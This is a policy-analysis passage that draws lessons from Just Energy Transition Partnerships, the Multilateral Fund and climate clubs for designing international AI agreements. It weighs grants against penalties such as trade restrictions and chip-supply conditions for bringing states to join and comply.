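Daley and Lawrie, in *The Just Energy Transition Partnerships are faltering*, think the partnerships have the right idea but are struggling with geopolitical tensions and host countries' growing debts. Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, wants to replace much of the debt with grants and give host countries more control. There is good evidence that the design was at fault. The grants were small, dozens of lenders had their own procedures, and some of the largest costs had no funder. The Multilateral Fund avoided most of these faults and achieved much more.

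The best objection is that better-designed finance might not have changed the outcome. The Climate Investment Funds offered South Africa $500 million to move off coal, as part of a plan worth about $2.6 billion including other lenders' money. Eskom still postponed its coal plant closures because the country was short of electricity. Donors may also have been unwilling to fund a better design. They chose loans because they did not want to give billions in grants, and they kept separate programmes because they wanted to control their own money.

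Several writers doubt that payments can do enough without penalties. Nordhaus concluded that a club that penalises non-members was the most promising way to cut emissions. Unger, in *Climate club politics*, found that real climate clubs were good at building members' skills and institutions but did not live up to hopes that small groups would be more effective. India's refusal also fits this view, because India valued coal and control over its own policy more than the likely loans.

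Some AI proposals rely heavily on penalties. On the forum LessWrong, eva b describes a coalition that would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members, then escalate to sanctions and finally to complete economic isolation. *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty would let members make and own AI chips under monitoring. The main reward for joining would be that other states would not act against those chips.

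The partnerships barely tested whether payment works. Indonesia never received an offer that would both compensate the owners of Cirebon-1 and pay for replacement electricity, so its refusal to close the plant shows only that an incomplete offer failed. Penalties also have problems, because they fall hardest on countries that depend on foreign technology and a rival supplier can make them ineffective.

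The partnerships' design seems the better explanation in Indonesia and Senegal, where no one funded identifiable costs. In Vietnam, the state's borrowing rules would have slowed even a generous loan, though grants might have avoided some of the delay. South Africa and India point to a limit on what payments can do, since neither government wanted to give up coal power while it feared electricity shortages.

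Many states could join an AI agreement without giving up anything so important, and for them a modest grant for inspectors and training might be enough. A state that has built its economic plans around data centres is closer to India's position. Persuading it to join would probably take a much larger payment, and perhaps also the risk of losing its chip supply. The Global Climate Policy Project, based at MIT, has outlined a climate coalition that would attract poorer countries with finance, technology and training while measuring what members do. An AI coalition could do the same, but it would need to measure compliance before releasing the more dangerous benefits.
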